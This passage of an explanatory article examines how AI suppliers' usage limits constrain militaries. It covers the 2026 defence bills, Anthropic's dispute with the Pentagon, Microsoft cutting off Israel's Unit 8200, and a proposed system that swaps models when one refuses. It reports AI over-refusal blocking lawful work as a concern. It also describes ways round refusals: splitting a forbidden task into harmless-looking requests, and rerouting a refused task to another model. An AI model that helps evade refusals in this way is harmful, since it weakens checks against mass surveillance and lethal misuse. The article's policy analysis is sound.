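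The draft mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on human responsibility for lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

The draft would not ban the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

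The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would set up a programme to report and fix AI failures in the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House committee's version also included a plan to put AI models on Pentagon platforms faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the defence bill a week before the House vote because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

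Even if the Senate's AI rules fail this year, they have a good chance of returning. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and Reed is in line to lead the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### How a supplier's limits work in practice

A contract term is an effective safeguard only if the supplier can discover a breach and act on it. Gantt doubts that Anthropic could do either, because it almost certainly cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude on some classified systems, and judges would be very reluctant to stop a president from using AI in a military operation. The Center for American Progress makes a similar point about the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's use in the raid became a public issue only after someone told the press.

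Training a model to refuse certain requests works without anyone monitoring its use, even on an isolated network. According to Ball, OpenAI relies on this approach. Its model could evaluate whether a request amounts to mass surveillance and refuse if it does.

But a model has little information about the situation behind a request. An analyst who asks it to match a thousand phones to home addresses might be looking for missing soldiers or making a list of protesters. A user can also divide a forbidden task into smaller requests that each look harmless. And a model that refuses too readily blocks lawful work, which was one of the appeals court's concerns about Claude. Semafor reported that Michael told a podcast he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from its maker, though he was happy for Boeing to design airliners with it.

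If AI systems replace many soldiers and officials, as in the coup scenarios, a model's trained refusals might be one of the few remaining checks on whoever gives the orders.

A supplier's power to stop service depends on who runs the computers. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, so it could only withhold the next version. A cloud company that runs the service itself can end it immediately.

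### Microsoft and the Israeli army

Microsoft used that power in September 2025. The previous month, the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

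The Microsoft case shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army, but it was journalists who discovered the problem. Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review found no breach. It said that in the later investigation it relied on its own business records, such as emails and financial statements, and did not read the customer's stored data. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

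Microsoft took a smaller risk than Anthropic, because Israel could not bar Microsoft from the American market or give it orders under the Defense Production Act. The case also reveals a gap in the argument that elected governments should decide, because most of the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections. Likewise, foreigners whom the Pentagon watches cannot vote in American elections. Anthropic's standard policy forbids tracking any person without consent, but the limit the company defended in the Pentagon talks covered only Americans.

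### Systems in which any model can be replaced

The Pentagon could avoid some of these disputes by making its suppliers interchangeable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software around the model and treat the model as a replaceable part. This software would send each task to a model, check the answer against the state's rules, and pass it to an officer. No answer could trigger an attack without human approval. The software would also record which model and version produced the answer.

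Suppose an officer wants a summary of ship movements and the first model refuses. The software sends the same request to a second model. Both models return answers in the same format, so the officer's other systems need no changes. Wei and Shu list five ways in which a supplier can constrain an army, and their design deals with some better than others:

| How the supplier constrains the army | What the design does | What it leaves unsolved |
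|---|---|---|
| Limits in the model or the contract | Sends the task to another model | Every good model may refuse |
| Updates that change the model's behaviour | Keeps the old version available | The old version falls behind |
| Threats to withdraw service | Switches to a substitute | The substitute may be worse |
| Hidden reasons for a refusal | Records requests, versions and answers | Records may not explain the refusal |
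| Habits that staff form around one model | Puts all answers in a common format | Staff still learn to work with a favourite |

The paper reports no experiment and leaves out how its design works, citing trade secrets, so it is more a list of requirements than proof that such a system would work. Replacing a model also takes more than a common format, because two models can make different mistakes with the same data and staff have to test the new one on each task. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests how hard this can be.

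If the design did work, a refusal by one supplier would have little effect as long as another agreed, so the most permissive supplier would in practice set the limit for all of them. The state's own rules, which the software enforces, would matter much more. An army could build strict rules into the software, or almost none.

Open-weight models take this further, because a developer has little control over a model once an army has downloaded it. Grogan adds that the army would no longer depend on the supplier's finances or its staff's security clearances.

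Grogan also claims that open models had matched commercial ones on most tasks by early 2026. This may be true of summaries and translation, but the leading open model was still well behind the best closed ones in government tests of hacking ability that summer. For its hardest work, an army may still have to choose between the best model and one without a supplier's limits.
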